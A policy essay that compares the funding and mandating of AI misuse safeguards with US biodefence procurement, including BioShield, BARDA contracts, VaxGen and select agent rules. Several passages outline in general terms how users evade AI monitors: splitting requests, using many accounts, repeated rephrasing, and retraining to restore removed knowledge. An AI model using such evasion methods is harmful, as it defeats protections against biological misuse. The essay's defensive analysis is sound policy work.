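Marburg virus, which causes a severe haemorrhagic fever, is on two US government lists. Homeland Security determined in 2006 that it was a material threat, which made a vaccine eligible for purchase with BioShield money. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) also lists it as a "select agent", so a laboratory must register with the government to keep the virus. Officials use the word "requirement" both for the vaccine's specification, which is an acquisition requirement, and for the laboratory's regulatory duty to register.

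If the government finds that an AI capability is a threat, it could specify a safeguard and pay for it, or it could order companies to protect the public at their own expense. For several safeguards, it would probably need to do both.

### A specification for a vaccine

In biodefence, the Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise sets acquisition requirements. BARDA's *Requirements Setting* describes the process in the enterprise's early years. Officials started from Homeland Security's attack scenario and the estimated casualties, and wrote four papers. One gave the scientific background on the agent. Another worked out which kinds of product the country would need after such an attack, and how many. A third set out a policy on use, covering questions such as who should get a scarce drug first. The fourth described the product itself.

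That description amounts to a target product profile, a list of the features a product should have, such as the disease it prevents, the dose, the packaging and the shelf life. It gives "minimum acceptable" and "ideal" characteristics, so a company can see what it must achieve to make a sale and which further improvements the government would value. In July 2026 the World Health Organization published a profile with a similar structure for a vaccine against Bundibugyo virus, a relative of Ebola, but it was responding to an international emergency that had already begun (WHO, 2026).

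BARDA's July 2025 request for proposals, *Solicitation, Offer and Award*, covers one vaccine against Marburg and another against Sudan virus, also a relative of Ebola. BARDA gives priority to single-dose vaccines, so one needing three injections would be a weak candidate. Each vaccine must be intended for healthy adults aged 18 to 65 and remain stable in storage for at least four years. BARDA may buy up to 500,000 licensed courses of each.

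The process was slow. The enterprise issued product requirements for Marburg and Ebola in July 2014, about eight years after the determination, and BARDA's request followed 11 years later. Marburg can kill up to 90% of the people it infects, and in July 2025 it still had no licensed vaccine.

An acquisition requirement doesn't oblige the government or anyone else to meet it. According to ASPR's *2024 Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise (PHEMCE) Strategy and Implementation Plan* (2024), the enterprise makes recommendations that agencies may carry out if they have the funding, which they often lack. ASPR estimates that good preparation against every priority threat would cost $66.9 billion over five years, and that flat funding would leave $33.5 billion of that, about half, uncovered. A list of AI safeguards could easily be underfunded in the same way.

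Reviews would also have to be more frequent. In its 2024 plan, ASPR aimed to update the scenarios behind these requirements for a quarter of the threats each year, so a full cycle would take about four years. That may be fast enough for anthrax, but it is much too slow for AI, since four years covers almost the whole history of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022.

### A duty on laboratories

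The Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention runs with the Department of Agriculture, starts from a different finding, that an agent has "the potential to pose a severe threat to public health and safety". The HHS Secretary lists such agents under eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*. Unless an exemption applies, eCFR's *Registration and related security risk assessments* requires a certificate to possess, use or transfer a listed agent. This requirement applies to every laboratory that holds the agent, whether or not it seeks anything from the government.

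Marburg, Ebola and anthrax are in the strictest category, Tier 1, which carries additional duties. The government also checks compliance. The Federal Select Agent Program's *2024 FSAP Annual Report Infographic* (2025) lists 196 inspections in 2024, and 18 people were denied access that year (Federal Select Agent Program, 2025). The list changes over time. The Department of Agriculture reviews its part every two years and published the results of a review in December 2024, according to Justia's *Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service December 17, 2024* (2024).

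The programme's rule for excluding weakened strains would suit AI well. A laboratory can ask HHS to exclude a weakened strain that no longer poses a severe threat. HHS must answer in writing, and if it refuses, the laboratory can ask it to reconsider and must receive written reasons. The exclusion ends if anyone restores the strain's virulence. Similarly, a developer could ask to exclude a model after removing a dangerous capability from it. If someone retrained a copy to restore that capability, as researchers partly did with Evo 2, the exclusion would end for that copy.

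The rules also exempt small amounts of some toxins. A research group can hold up to 1,000 milligrams of ricin without registering but only 1 milligram of botulinum toxin, because the limits depend on how dangerous each substance is. The Kill Switch bill's threshold depends instead on how much a model cost to train.

Registration would be harder for AI in one respect. A laboratory generally knows whether it has Marburg virus, but a cloud company may host thousands of models without knowing what each can do. A duty on everyone who holds a dangerous model would work only if the government kept a list of models in which testers had found the capability.

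### What each kind of requirement lacks

The government uses both a Marburg vaccine and laboratory inspections because a vaccine would not stop a careless laboratory from losing a vial, and inspections would not protect anyone after an attack.

DNA screening shows why AI safeguards may need the same combination. Suppose the government paid for an excellent program that recognises dangerous sequences redesigned with AI. The most careful DNA synthesis companies would adopt it, and an attacker would order from one of the others. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) notes that US law did not require screening at the time and that some companies did not screen. Without a legal requirement to screen, protection depends more on the least careful company than on the quality of the program.

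A duty alone would have the opposite problem. Congress could order every DNA company to detect redesigned sequences by a certain date, but that would not create a program that could do it. Large companies might develop one, while small ones would buy whatever let them claim compliance. Nobody would have a duty to maintain the shared database of dangerous sequences that all the programs depend on.

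A funded safeguard requirement could join the two. The government would specify the screening program, pay for its development and updates, and give it to every DNA company. The law would then require each company to use it, or another program that passes the same test, starting six months after the first program passes. The deadline would be counted from that date because one fixed in the law could arrive before any program existed.

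If every company uses the same program, an attacker who finds one way around it can order from any of them. The government could reduce this risk by paying for two programs that work differently, though that would cost more and companies might find it a nuisance to run both.

A purchase contract can impose duties. BARDA's Marburg request lets the government place an official in the contractor's factory on seven days' notice and requires a security plan that BARDA audits every year. These terms bind only a company that signs the contract. A small vaccine firm may accept them gladly, but a developer as large as Anthropic has much less reason to, so the government would have to rely mostly on regulation for safeguards inside the largest AI companies.

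### The safeguards a requirement could name

It helps to sort safeguards by where they operate, because this determines who can install them and how somebody could defeat them.

A developer can build safeguards into the model by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, trying to remove the knowledge afterwards, or training the model to refuse certain requests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, each method has a weakness. Filtering the data can also remove knowledge that vaccine researchers need, and a model may work out some of the missing facts from harmless ones. Users can sometimes recover removed knowledge by retraining the model on a small amount of data. Refusal training changes what the model does without removing the capability. But only safeguards built into the model stay with an open-weight model after someone downloads it. A useful specification would state how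 much effort they must withstand, such as a month's work by three skilled engineers with $10,000 of computing.

A developer can control access to a model by checking users' identities and releasing it to trusted groups first, and can run separate programs that monitor questions and answers. But a determined user can split a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts or spread it over several accounts. The Forum also warns that an outright refusal may lead an attacker to try other methods and make the misuse harder to see. One experimental alternative is to slow down the answers or make them worse without telling the user. This could seriously mislead a legitimate researcher, so a government should hesitate before paying for it.

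All the access safeguards depend on securing the model's weights (the trained parameters), because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's monitor or identity checks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found commitments to protect the weights in 11 of the 12 company policies it examined. A requirement would need to specify which attackers the security must stop, because measures that stop a criminal gang may not stop a foreign intelligence service. This kind of security is irrelevant for open-weight models.

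Safeguards in society at large include DNA screening, identity checks on buyers of specialised equipment, and oversight of laboratories that carry out experiments for remote customers. The main safeguard against cyberattacks is software repair. A specification might require that 95% of hospitals install a fix for a serious flaw within 14 days, which would cover installation, a slow process, as well as finding the flaw. These measures help regardless of which model the attacker used. The Forum expects that as capable models become cheaper, developers' own safeguards may become obsolete because others will train equally capable models without such safeguards.

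IFP applies similar reasoning to medicine when it asks Congress to let HHS invest more in products that don't depend on knowing the agent beforehand. An AI programme would be too narrow if it tied every safeguard to one capability of one generation of models. Faster software repair would help against almost any model that can attack computers.

Several safeguards together can let far fewer attackers through than one, provided they fail for different reasons. If a monitor stops 90% of attackers and DNA screening independently stops 90% of the rest, only 1% get past both. If the same trick defeats both, such as disguising the sequence so that neither program detects it, close to 10% could get through. The government should therefore have testers attack the safeguards together as well as separately.

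### An illustration: from a biological finding to a specification

Suppose an official finds that some AI systems at least double the chance that a person with a science degree but no laboratory training can produce a dangerous influenza virus. The government decides to obtain a monitor that reads questions and answers about biology and blocks the dangerous ones, and that any developer can use with a model. The specification might look like this (all the numbers are invented).

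| | Minimum acceptable | Ideal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users covered | Everyone who reaches the model through its developer, including free accounts and business customers | Also everyone using a copy hosted by a cloud company |
| Detection under expert testing | 95% of dangerous requests | 99% of dangerous requests |
| False refusals | At most 1 in 1,000 legitimate biology questions | At most 1 in 10,000 |
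| Deadline | Nine months after the contract | Four months after the contract |
| Retesting | Every three months and before each new model | Also within a week after anyone publishes a way round it |

The specification needs a limit on false refusals because a company could otherwise reach 100% detection by refusing every question about biology. It leaves the method open so that firms with different designs can compete. The deadline is short by biodefence standards because a monitor delivered in three years would protect models that few people still used.

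Expert testing here means testing by biologists who know what an attacker would need, working with people skilled at evading filters. A fixed set of obvious questions would give a much higher detection rate, but that rate would be poor evidence of how well the filters detect a determined user.

Even under expert testing, 95% is less protection than it seems, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who rephrases a question 50 times has about a 92% chance of getting at least one answer. Closing an account after three blocked requests would cut this to about 14% per account. But with ten accounts the attacker's chance would rise to 79%, so the monitor also needs some form of identity check. Real attempts are also not independent, since a trick that works once will often work again. The testers should therefore also try to get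 through a complete route and report how far they got.

### Ten thousand false alarms a day

Because attackers are so rare, a monitor can meet the false-refusal limit and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose users ask 10 million biology questions a day, of which 10 are malicious. A monitor that meets the minimum would catch 9.5 of the 10 on average and wrongly flag 0.1% of the legitimate questions, or about 10,000 a day. Only about one alarm in 1,050 would be genuine. This is the base-rate problem, which arises when the target is so rare that a small error rate on everything else produces far more false alarms than real ones.

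How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If the monitor only blocked the question, a biologist who asks 50 questions a day would have one wrongly blocked every 20 days, which is irritating but tolerable. If someone had to spend five minutes reviewing each alarm, the company would need more than 100 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. If the company reported every alarm to the police, almost all the reports would concern innocent people.

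The average also doesn't show who gets refused. Virus researchers' questions resemble an attacker's much more than botanists' questions do. If virus researchers ask 1% of the questions but receive half of the false alarms, the monitor would refuse 5% of their questions while still meeting the overall limit. They are also the most likely to be working on a vaccine. The specification should set a separate limit for them, perhaps with easier access for those whose institutions vouch for them.

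Making the monitor stricter would be an inefficient way to catch more attackers. If detection rose from 95% to 99% and the false-alarm rate rose to 1%, the monitor would catch 0.4 more malicious questions a day and wrongly flag about 90,000 more legitimate ones.

A second check on the flagged questions would do better. If it kept 90% of the genuine alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 8.6 genuine alarms and 100 false ones would remain each day, few enough for people to read. But the system would then catch 86% of malicious questions instead of 95%. It could avoid that loss by still refusing every flagged question and using the second check only to decide which ones to investigate. The second check would also need different information from the first, such as the account's behaviour over several weeks. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that it is hard to define suspicious patterns without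 invading users' privacy or flagging harmless research.

### Who would certify an AI safeguard

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a vaccine works, so BARDA does not have to. Under the Marburg request, a company cannot move on to the main safety trials until the FDA agrees with its plan for obtaining approval. In a 2025 BARDA request for antibiotics, a product qualified only if the FDA had approved it within the last 15 years or had favourably reviewed the plan for its final trials.

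The arrangement works badly when the regulator has not decided what it will require. GAO found that at the start of the first BioShield contract, for an anthrax vaccine, neither the FDA nor the company knew what data the FDA would require before allowing emergency use. The FDA settled this only later. GAO concluded that this contributed to "confusion over the acceptance criteria", and recommended that HHS state all critical requirements at the outset. AI safeguards have no equivalent regulator, so a company asked to deliver 95% detection could reasonably ask who will measure it and with which questions.

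Medicine offers a precedent for testing against a danger that nobody can ethically reproduce. Researchers cannot infect volunteers with Marburg to see whether a vaccine protects them. Under its "Animal Rule", the FDA can approve such a product based on animal studies of its effectiveness and evidence that it is safe in people. BARDA's request also provides for testing the vaccines in a real outbreak if one occurs. Expert testers could similarly stand in for real attackers when a safeguard is new, and the certifier could revise its judgement as companies report actual attempts at misuse.

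Certificates for AI safeguards would need to expire much sooner than those for vaccines. A vaccine that works this year will usually work next year, but a way around a monitor can spread online within hours of its discovery. A certificate should therefore name the exact version of the safeguard and the models it protects, and expire after a few months unless the safeguard is retested.

This would create a lot of work. If 30 products each needed four tests a year, and each test took 500 hours of expert time, the testing would take 60,000 hours a year, or about 35 full-time testers. CAISI has a small budget and many other duties, so it could not easily take this on. Government testers have the advantage of being able to use classified information about what attackers are trying to do. But if one department both buys and certifies a safeguard, its officials may be reluctant to report that they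 wasted the money. HHS gives these two roles to different officials, with BARDA signing the contracts for drugs and the FDA approving them.

Licensed private auditors could expand faster. To keep them independent of the companies they test, the government could assign auditors at random, pay them from a fee charged to all developers, and withdraw the licence of any auditor that repeatedly misses faults. The government would still need staff who can recognise a missed fault.

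CAISI should probably write the tests, keep some of the questions secret and check perhaps one certificate in ten itself, while auditors do the routine work. The government should do all the testing of safeguards against the most dangerous capabilities, because testers may need classified information.

### Writing the response before the trigger

AI companies already link capabilities to safeguards through if-then commitments. Under these commitments, if a trigger is met, usually one of the company's capability thresholds, the company will take an action such as protecting the model's weights better or delaying a release until the safeguards are ready. In December 2025, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the 12 company policies it reviewed and conditions for halting development in eight.

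A company can change such a commitment when it becomes inconvenient. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). California's Senate Bill 53 makes these commitments partly binding by requiring large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Each developer still writes its own framework, so the law enforces its current commitments without ensuring that they are good.

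Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that publishing the trigger is not enough, because companies and governments also need to know how others will decide what to do when it occurs. Otherwise they will first discuss this during the crisis. He cites experiments based on climate change in which players can avoid a shared disaster if together they contribute enough money. When they don't know how much is enough, cooperation collapses, even among players who want to cooperate, because each doubts that the others will pay. AI developers are in a similar position if they cannot tell whether their competitors will also delay a release.

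A rule is also easier to agree on in advance. Before a model exists, a developer does not know whether it or a competitor will cross the threshold first, so it has some reason to accept a fair rule. Once it has spent billions on a model and set a release date, it will find reasons why the rule should not apply. Officials who have only hours to act will also use whatever power is most readily available, as the Commerce Department did with export controls in June.

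Mengesha proposes a registry in which developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file their plans for a common set of scenarios. Each plan would state the trigger, the action and the resources set aside for it. A public authority could then look for conflicts, such as a cloud company's plan to shut down a model that a hospital relies on to defend its network. To discourage empty promises, companies might post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act. Mengesha acknowledges that companies may resist, because vague plans leave them more room to negotiate with regulators and competitors.

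A plan written in advance can also be wrong. Planners may expect a chatbot that coaches novices, and the threat may turn out to be a robot that does the laboratory work. The planned response should therefore be a default that an official can override by publishing the reasons. Overriding a default is much quicker than designing a response from nothing.

For the influenza example, the plan might begin when testers confirm that a new model has the capability named in the finding. Within a day, the developer switches on a certified monitor. Within three days, DNA companies add the relevant sequences to their screening programs. Within a week, the government releases money for expert testing of the new model with the monitor in place, and the testers report within 30 days. If no certified monitor exists by then, the developer limits detailed answers about viruses to verified institutions until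 one does. The developer must also build and test that restriction beforehand, because it may be the only safeguard available when the plan begins.

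## Purchase commitments and the record of Project BioShield

An emergency plan can use only products that already exist, so somebody has to pay to develop them years before anyone knows whether the emergency will come. Companies pay to develop most medicines and later recover the cost from patients and insurers. Nobody has caught smallpox since 1978, so a company that develops a smallpox drug has no patients to sell it to. Under Project BioShield, Congress tried to make up for the lack of customers by promising that the government would buy such products.

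### Why there is no ordinary market

Sandeep Patel, who ran BARDA's investment division from 2020 to 2024, uses Ebola as his example in Statecraft's *How to Invest Federal Funds Like a VC*. Only governments buy Ebola vaccines, because outbreaks are unpredictable and rarely reach ordinary American hospitals, and no insurance system pays for treating the disease. Patel considers chemical attacks and radiation exposure equally unattractive to industry.

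A company that planned to sell a drug at a very high price during a disaster would have to develop and manufacture it beforehand, with no income in the meantime. The government would also probably not let it charge what frightened people were willing to pay. During the anthrax attacks of October 2001, the Secretary of Health and Human Services raised the possibility of overriding Bayer's patent on the antibiotic Cipro. Bayer cut its price to the government from $1.77 a tablet to 95 cents.

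A government could also wait until a company has developed a drug and then offer to buy it. By then the company has spent its money and has only one possible customer. The government can offer little more than the cost of manufacturing, and the company would lose more by refusing. A company that foresees this will not start work. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and agreeing on a price in advance solves it, provided the company trusts the government to pay.

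### Paying for research or for the result

The government can support a new medicine in two ways. It can pay for the research as it happens, usually through a grant or a contract that reimburses costs (push funding). Or it can make a purchase commitment and pay when the product arrives (pull funding).

Under push funding, officials have to choose which companies to back, and taxpayers bear the cost of failure. A purchase commitment shifts that cost to the company's investors. The company usually knows more than officials do about its chances, and it has less reason to pursue a hopeless project when its own money is at stake.

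The disadvantage is that the company must finance several years of work before it earns anything. A large drug company can do that, but a small biotechnology firm has to persuade investors. The buyer must also be able to describe the product in advance. Push funding is therefore better for early research, when nobody knows what a successful product would look like.

### How large the promise has to be

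A company will accept a purchase commitment only if the purchase is worth at least

C(1 + r)^t / (pq)

where C is the cost of development, r is the discount rate (the yearly return that investors could expect elsewhere), t is the number of years until delivery, p is the chance that the product works, and q is the chance that the government keeps its promise.

If investors put C into something else, they would have C(1 + r)^t after t years. If they put it into the drug, they receive the value of the purchase only if the drug works and the government pays, which has probability pq. The purchase must therefore be worth at least C(1 + r)^t/(pq).

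Suppose development costs $200 million, the discount rate is 10%, delivery takes five years, and the product has a 30% chance of working. The $200 million would have grown to about $322 million if invested elsewhere. If the company is certain that the government will pay, it needs a purchase worth about $1.07 billion. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that the government will not pay, it needs about $1.34 billion.

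Both figures are more than five times the cost of development. Seven out of ten such projects would fail and earn nothing, so on average the company only just earns its 10%, although figures this high could look like profiteering when it delivers.

The company's doubt raises the price by about $270 million. The government has to offer the higher price even if it always intended to pay, because the company decides based on what it believes. A government can therefore get the same product for less by making its promise more credible, such as by setting the money aside at the start.

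The calculation assumes that the company spends the whole $200 million on the first day. If it spent the money evenly over the five years, the required purchase would fall to about $900 million. The calculation also omits the cost of making the doses, which would raise the price, and sales to other countries, which would lower it.

The cost of development matters most. The FDA estimated, according to GAO, that a new vaccine costs between $500 million and $1.2 billion to develop. If development cost $500 million and the other numbers stayed the same, the purchase would have to be worth about $2.7 billion. BioShield's largest early contract, with VaxGen, was for $877.5 million. Purchases of that size could attract companies only if someone else had already paid for much of the research, as the National Institutes of Health often had.

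### The Special Reserve Fund

Congress appropriated the whole $5.6 billion for BioShield's first ten years at once. HHS could commit at most $3.4 billion of it by the end of fiscal year 2008, according to *Project BioShield Funding*, an archived HHS page. A company signing a contract in 2004 for delivery in 2010 could see that the money was already there and did not depend on six more Congressional budgets, so the arrangement raised q.

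Congress cancelled or transferred $2.291 billion, about 40% of the BioShield fund, between 2004 and 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service. About $1.8 billion went to BARDA for developing countermeasures, $304 million to basic research on infectious disease, and $137 million to preparations for pandemic influenza. Congress cancelled the remaining $25 million.

HHS committed the other $3.3 billion to purchases, an average of $330 million a year. Congress had planned for $560 million a year, but few products were ready to buy. Legislators who need money for something else are tempted to take it from a large unspent balance.

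The transfers used money that HHS had not yet committed, so companies with contracts did not lose their payments. The transfers therefore do not show that q was only about 60%. Companies still hoping for a contract had a smaller fund to compete for, although some of them benefited from BARDA's larger development budget.

The ten-year appropriation ended in 2013, and Congress has since funded BioShield annually. It provided $255 million for fiscal year 2014, less than half of the average of $560 million a year that it had authorised. The amount later rose to $510 million in 2016 and $735 million in 2020. ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026) gives $825 million for 2025 and $850 million for 2026, and requests $725 million for 2027. After inflation, even the 2026 amount is worth somewhat less than $560 million was in 2004.

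Annual funding also makes the timing uncertain. The President signed the law providing the 2026 money on 3 February 2026, four months after the fiscal year began. The Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* describes the law.

Developers told Congress that a multiyear fund helped them raise capital and win support from their own managers. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the Defense Department and NASA manage complicated purchases with annual appropriations. This is only partly reassuring, because a small vaccine company, unlike a large defence contractor, may have no other income while it waits. The Service also noted that the longer an advance appropriation lasts, the more opportunities later Congresses have to take the money back.

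### The VaxGen contract

The first BioShield contract, for a new anthrax vaccine, shows how a purchase commitment can fail even when the money is available. The existing vaccine, BioThrax, required six doses over 18 months. In 2002 the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases began funding two companies, VaxGen and the British firm Avecia, to develop a vaccine that needed no more than three doses. The institute reimbursed their costs and expected at least one to succeed.

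VaxGen's second research contract, due to run until October 2006, covered tests of whether the vaccine would survive storage and phase 2 trials, which test a product's dose and safety in a larger group of volunteers. HHS signed the purchase contract in November 2004, before it had the results. VaxGen had to deliver the first 25 million doses within two years, a schedule that industry experts told GAO was nearly impossible for any company.

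An HHS official put the vaccine's chance of success at 80% to 90%, while a senior VaxGen official put it at 10% to 15%. According to industry experts, a vaccine at that stage usually has about a 30% chance.

Under the break-even formula, with payment after three years and a discount rate of 10%, a contract worth $877.5 million would justify spending up to about $560 million if the chance of success was 85%. The limit would fall to about $198 million at 30% and about $82 million at 12.5%. These amounts would have to cover both development and production.

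VaxGen signed anyway, and its officials told GAO that they were counting on HHS to be flexible about the schedule. A small company may also have less to lose than the formula assumes, since a large government contract makes it easier to attract investors, and its owners can lose no more than they have put in. There is therefore less reason to expect a small company to turn down a project it privately thinks will fail.

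The vaccine proved unstable in storage. VaxGen never had more than 120 employees, and its chief scientist left during the phase 2 work. When the company struggled with early parts of its research contract, the institute cancelled some later parts to free up money. In May 2006 HHS extended the deadline for first deliveries by two years, but in November the FDA blocked the next trial. VaxGen presented more data on 13 December, which the FDA found insufficient, according to an HHS official in CIDRAP's *HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract*. HHS then terminated the contract.

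The public lost very little money. According to the Congressional Research Service, VaxGen kept about $2 million that it had spent on security improvements HHS required. The purchase commitment worked as intended in that the government did not pay for a vaccine it never received. But the country had relied for two years on a company that expected to fail, and still had no new anthrax vaccine.

HHS also weakened the case for the new vaccine by buying BioThrax as a temporary measure. The FDA told VaxGen in January 2006 that doctors would use the new vaccine in an emergency only after the BioThrax ran out.

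### Milestone payments and BARDA

In December 2006, the month HHS terminated the contract, Congress allowed BioShield to pay up to half of a contract's value before delivery, as a company meets agreed milestones. The same law created BARDA, which can also pay for late-stage development under separate contracts.

Milestone payments reduce the size of the purchase a company needs because some of the money arrives sooner and is less risky. In the earlier example, suppose the company has a 60% chance of reaching a milestone after two years and, as before, a 30% chance of delivering after five. If the government pays half at the milestone and half on delivery, and the company is sure of being paid, the contract has to be worth only about $590 million instead of $1.07 billion.

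In return, the government accepts some of the risk of failure. There is a 30% chance that the company reaches the milestone and then fails, leaving the government with no product after paying about $290 million. Even so, the government's average spending would fall from about $322 million to $264 million, because it would no longer have to compensate investors for waiting so long.

Patel argues that milestones also let both sides start with a relatively small commitment and decide at each stage whether to continue. But milestones do not settle what happens after the last stage. He says companies most often ask whether there will be more money if they succeed. A BioShield purchase can provide some of that assurance, so BARDA's two kinds of contract are more useful together than separately.

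### What the first ten years bought

The table shows the money HHS committed from the original fund, based on the Congressional Research Service's figures.

| Threat | Product | Quantity | Amount | Company in 2014 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthrax | New vaccine | None | $2 million | VaxGen |
| Anthrax | BioThrax vaccine | 28.75 million doses | $700 million | Emergent BioSolutions |
| Anthrax | Raxibacumab, an antibody | 125,000 doses | $530 million | GlaxoSmithKline |
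| Anthrax | Immune globulin | 20,000 doses, half of them unfinished | $224 million | Cangene |
| Smallpox | Vaccine for people who cannot take the older one | 24 million doses | $652 million | Bavarian Nordic |
| Smallpox | Tecovirimat, an antiviral | 1.7 million courses | $433 million | SIGA Technologies |
| Botulism | Antitoxin | 200,000 doses | $476 million | Cangene |
| Radiation | Four drugs | Various | $234 million | Four companies |
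| Nerve agents | Midazolam, for seizures | About 1.5 million injectors and vials | $58 million | Pfizer |

This is a reasonable record for products with so little commercial appeal. Five of them had no FDA approval of any kind when HHS bought them: raxibacumab, the immune globulin, the newer smallpox vaccine, tecovirimat and the botulism antitoxin. The FDA later approved all five, the last in 2019. HHS had judged them more accurately than it judged VaxGen's vaccine, perhaps because most were further along in development.

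ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) reports that BARDA's investments had led to 110 FDA approvals, licences and clearances by March 2026, up from 86 in January 2024. That total covers all of BARDA's work, including influenza and tests for disease, so it overstates what BioShield alone achieved. Approvals also measure output rather than safety. Nobody has attacked the United States with smallpox or botulinum toxin, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it is difficult to say how much safer the programme has made the country.

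### Tecovirimat

In May 2011 SIGA, a small company, won its contract to supply the government with the smallpox treatment tecovirimat, at about $255 per course. It began delivering the drug to the stockpile in 2013, five years before the FDA approved it. SIGA was the government's only supplier of a smallpox treatment when it filed for bankruptcy protection in September 2014, after losing a lawsuit to another company, PharmAthene, over an agreement about the drug. The company survived the bankruptcy.

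The FDA approved tecovirimat in July 2018, the first drug it had approved for smallpox. SIGA received a priority review voucher and sold it for $95 million, more than a fifth of the value of its original contract. HHS signed a second contract that September, worth up to about $600 million, partly to replace courses that would expire.

This was a success on BioShield's own terms, because a small company developed a drug that had almost no private market, the FDA approved it, and the government has it in stock. The drug's effectiveness in people is less certain, because the FDA approved it under the Animal Rule, based on studies of animals infected with related viruses.

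When mpox, a disease related to smallpox, spread in 2022, doctors gave the drug to thousands of patients. In two trials reported in 2024, it healed skin lesions no faster than a placebo. The trials do not show that the purchase was a mistake, because smallpox is much more dangerous and patients might benefit more from earlier treatment. But a buyer can receive exactly what it ordered and still be unsure how well it works.

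### Dependence on Emergent

Each of the main BioShield products had a single supplier. Emergent BioSolutions made the only licensed anthrax vaccine, and it became even more important to the government by buying other suppliers and products for the stockpile. It acquired VaxGen's unfinished vaccine in 2008, Cangene in 2014 and raxibacumab in 2017. By the end of 2017 Emergent owned four products that accounted for $1.93 billion of the original fund's purchases, or about 58%.

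Dependence on one supplier weakens the government's position in negotiations. HHS had no other licensed anthrax vaccine besides BioThrax, and up to 2014 it paid an average of about $24 a dose, compared with the $11.70 it had agreed with VaxGen. The two vaccines and the dates differ, and VaxGen's price may have been unrealistically low.

A single supplier can also fail. In 2021 Emergent had to discard about 15 million doses' worth of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine after contamination at its Baltimore factory. The accident did not affect the anthrax vaccine, which Emergent makes in Michigan, but a similar accident there could interrupt the supply.

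This is partly because several companies can't easily survive in a market with one customer and no regular sales. A government can support competition by offering a larger purchase. In the earlier example, suppose two companies each have an independent 30% chance of success, and the government will buy from only one, choosing at random if both succeed. Each company then has a 25.5% chance of winning the contract and needs a purchase worth about $1.26 billion, instead of $1.07 billion. The chance that at least one succeeds rises from 30% to 51%.

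That seems a good bargain when the threat is serious, although the government would spend twice as much on average because it would get a product more often. It would still end up with one supplier. To keep two suppliers, it would have to split its orders for as long as it wanted the product.

BARDA later paid Emergent to develop an improved anthrax vaccine, which requires two doses. The FDA approved it in July 2023, nearly 19 years after HHS signed the contract with VaxGen.

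### Stock that expires

Vaccines and drugs lose their potency, so the government has to keep replacing unused doses in its stockpile. GAO found that BioThrax worth about $123 million would expire in 2008 and another $106 million worth in 2009. The Defense Department was giving soldiers the same vaccine. GAO recommended a shared inventory, so that soldiers would receive the older doses before they expired and HHS would receive fresh ones. The departments generally agreed but pointed to legal and financial obstacles.

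Another solution is to pay a manufacturer to hold extra stock and rotate it through normal sales. HHS did this with two of the radiation drugs, which hospitals also use for cancer patients. A smallpox drug can't be stocked this way because it has no normal sales.

The stockpile of the newer smallpox vaccine, which also protects against mpox, shrank because the government did not replace expiring doses in time. HHS had bought 24 million doses by 2014, but most had expired by the time mpox reached the United States in May 2022. According to press reports, the stockpile then held only about 2,400 usable doses in the country, although the government owned more in Denmark.

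These costs will grow as the FDA approves more BioShield products. After approval, responsibility for buying a product can pass from BARDA to the Strategic National Stockpile, which has a separate budget. ASPR estimates that the stockpile needs $8.2 billion for 2025 to 2029 but would receive about $4 billion if funding stayed at the level proposed for 2026. The stockpile has assumed responsibility for two BioShield products and expects to add up to 11 more by 2029.

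ASPR warns that products without a sustainable commercial market "may be lost" if the stockpile's budget cannot cover them. The government would then have paid to develop a drug and let its only manufacturer stop making it. For a company deciding whether to start developing a drug, the value of a purchase commitment therefore depends on later stockpile orders as well as the first contract.

### Threats outside the programme

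About 90% of HHS's purchases from the original fund were for anthrax, smallpox and botulism. HHS bought nothing against eight other material threats, according to the Congressional Research Service. Ordinary antibiotics work against some of these, such as plague, but Ebola had no approved treatment. HHS made its first BioShield purchases against Ebola only in September 2017, when it committed $170 million to two vaccines and two drugs.

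The fund is even less useful against a disease that is not on the list. Patel says planning around known threats leaves the country open to surprise, and cites the spread of Covid-19 by people without symptoms. ASPR's estimates support this, since about 65% of the spending it thinks necessary for 2025 to 2029 is for emerging infectious diseases and for products that work against several threats.

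BARDA's development budget for 2026 included $10 million for the unknown "Disease X". The administration's request for 2027 includes nothing for it and would cut the development budget as a whole by about 31%, to $654 million. Funding for influenza, which has its own budget, would stay the same.

Congress can still fund purchase commitments against a new disease after an emergency has started. In July 2020 the government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine, if the FDA authorised it and the company delivered. Pfizer could finance the development itself, expected results within months, and had customers worldwide. VaxGen had none of these advantages. The agreement worked very well, but the pandemic had killed more than 100,000 Americans by the time the government signed it.

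ASPR's multiyear budget is meant to show companies and Congress what the government will need. The law requires a new version by 15 March every year, but the previous one appeared in March 2024 and the current one in July 2026. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reported that the current version estimates BARDA will need $33.2 billion for 2027 to 2029, compared with the $5.3 billion it would receive at the 2026 level. ASPR calculated these needs without considering competing priorities. Because the stated need is six times the likely budget, companies can learn little from it about which products the government will buy.

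### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

A better-known purchase commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcal bacteria, which cause pneumonia and meningitis. In the 2000s these bacteria killed hundreds of thousands of young children a year, mostly in countries too poor to pay for a new vaccine. In 2009 Italy, the United Kingdom, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation put $1.5 billion into an advance market commitment, a promise to add to the price companies would receive for each dose.

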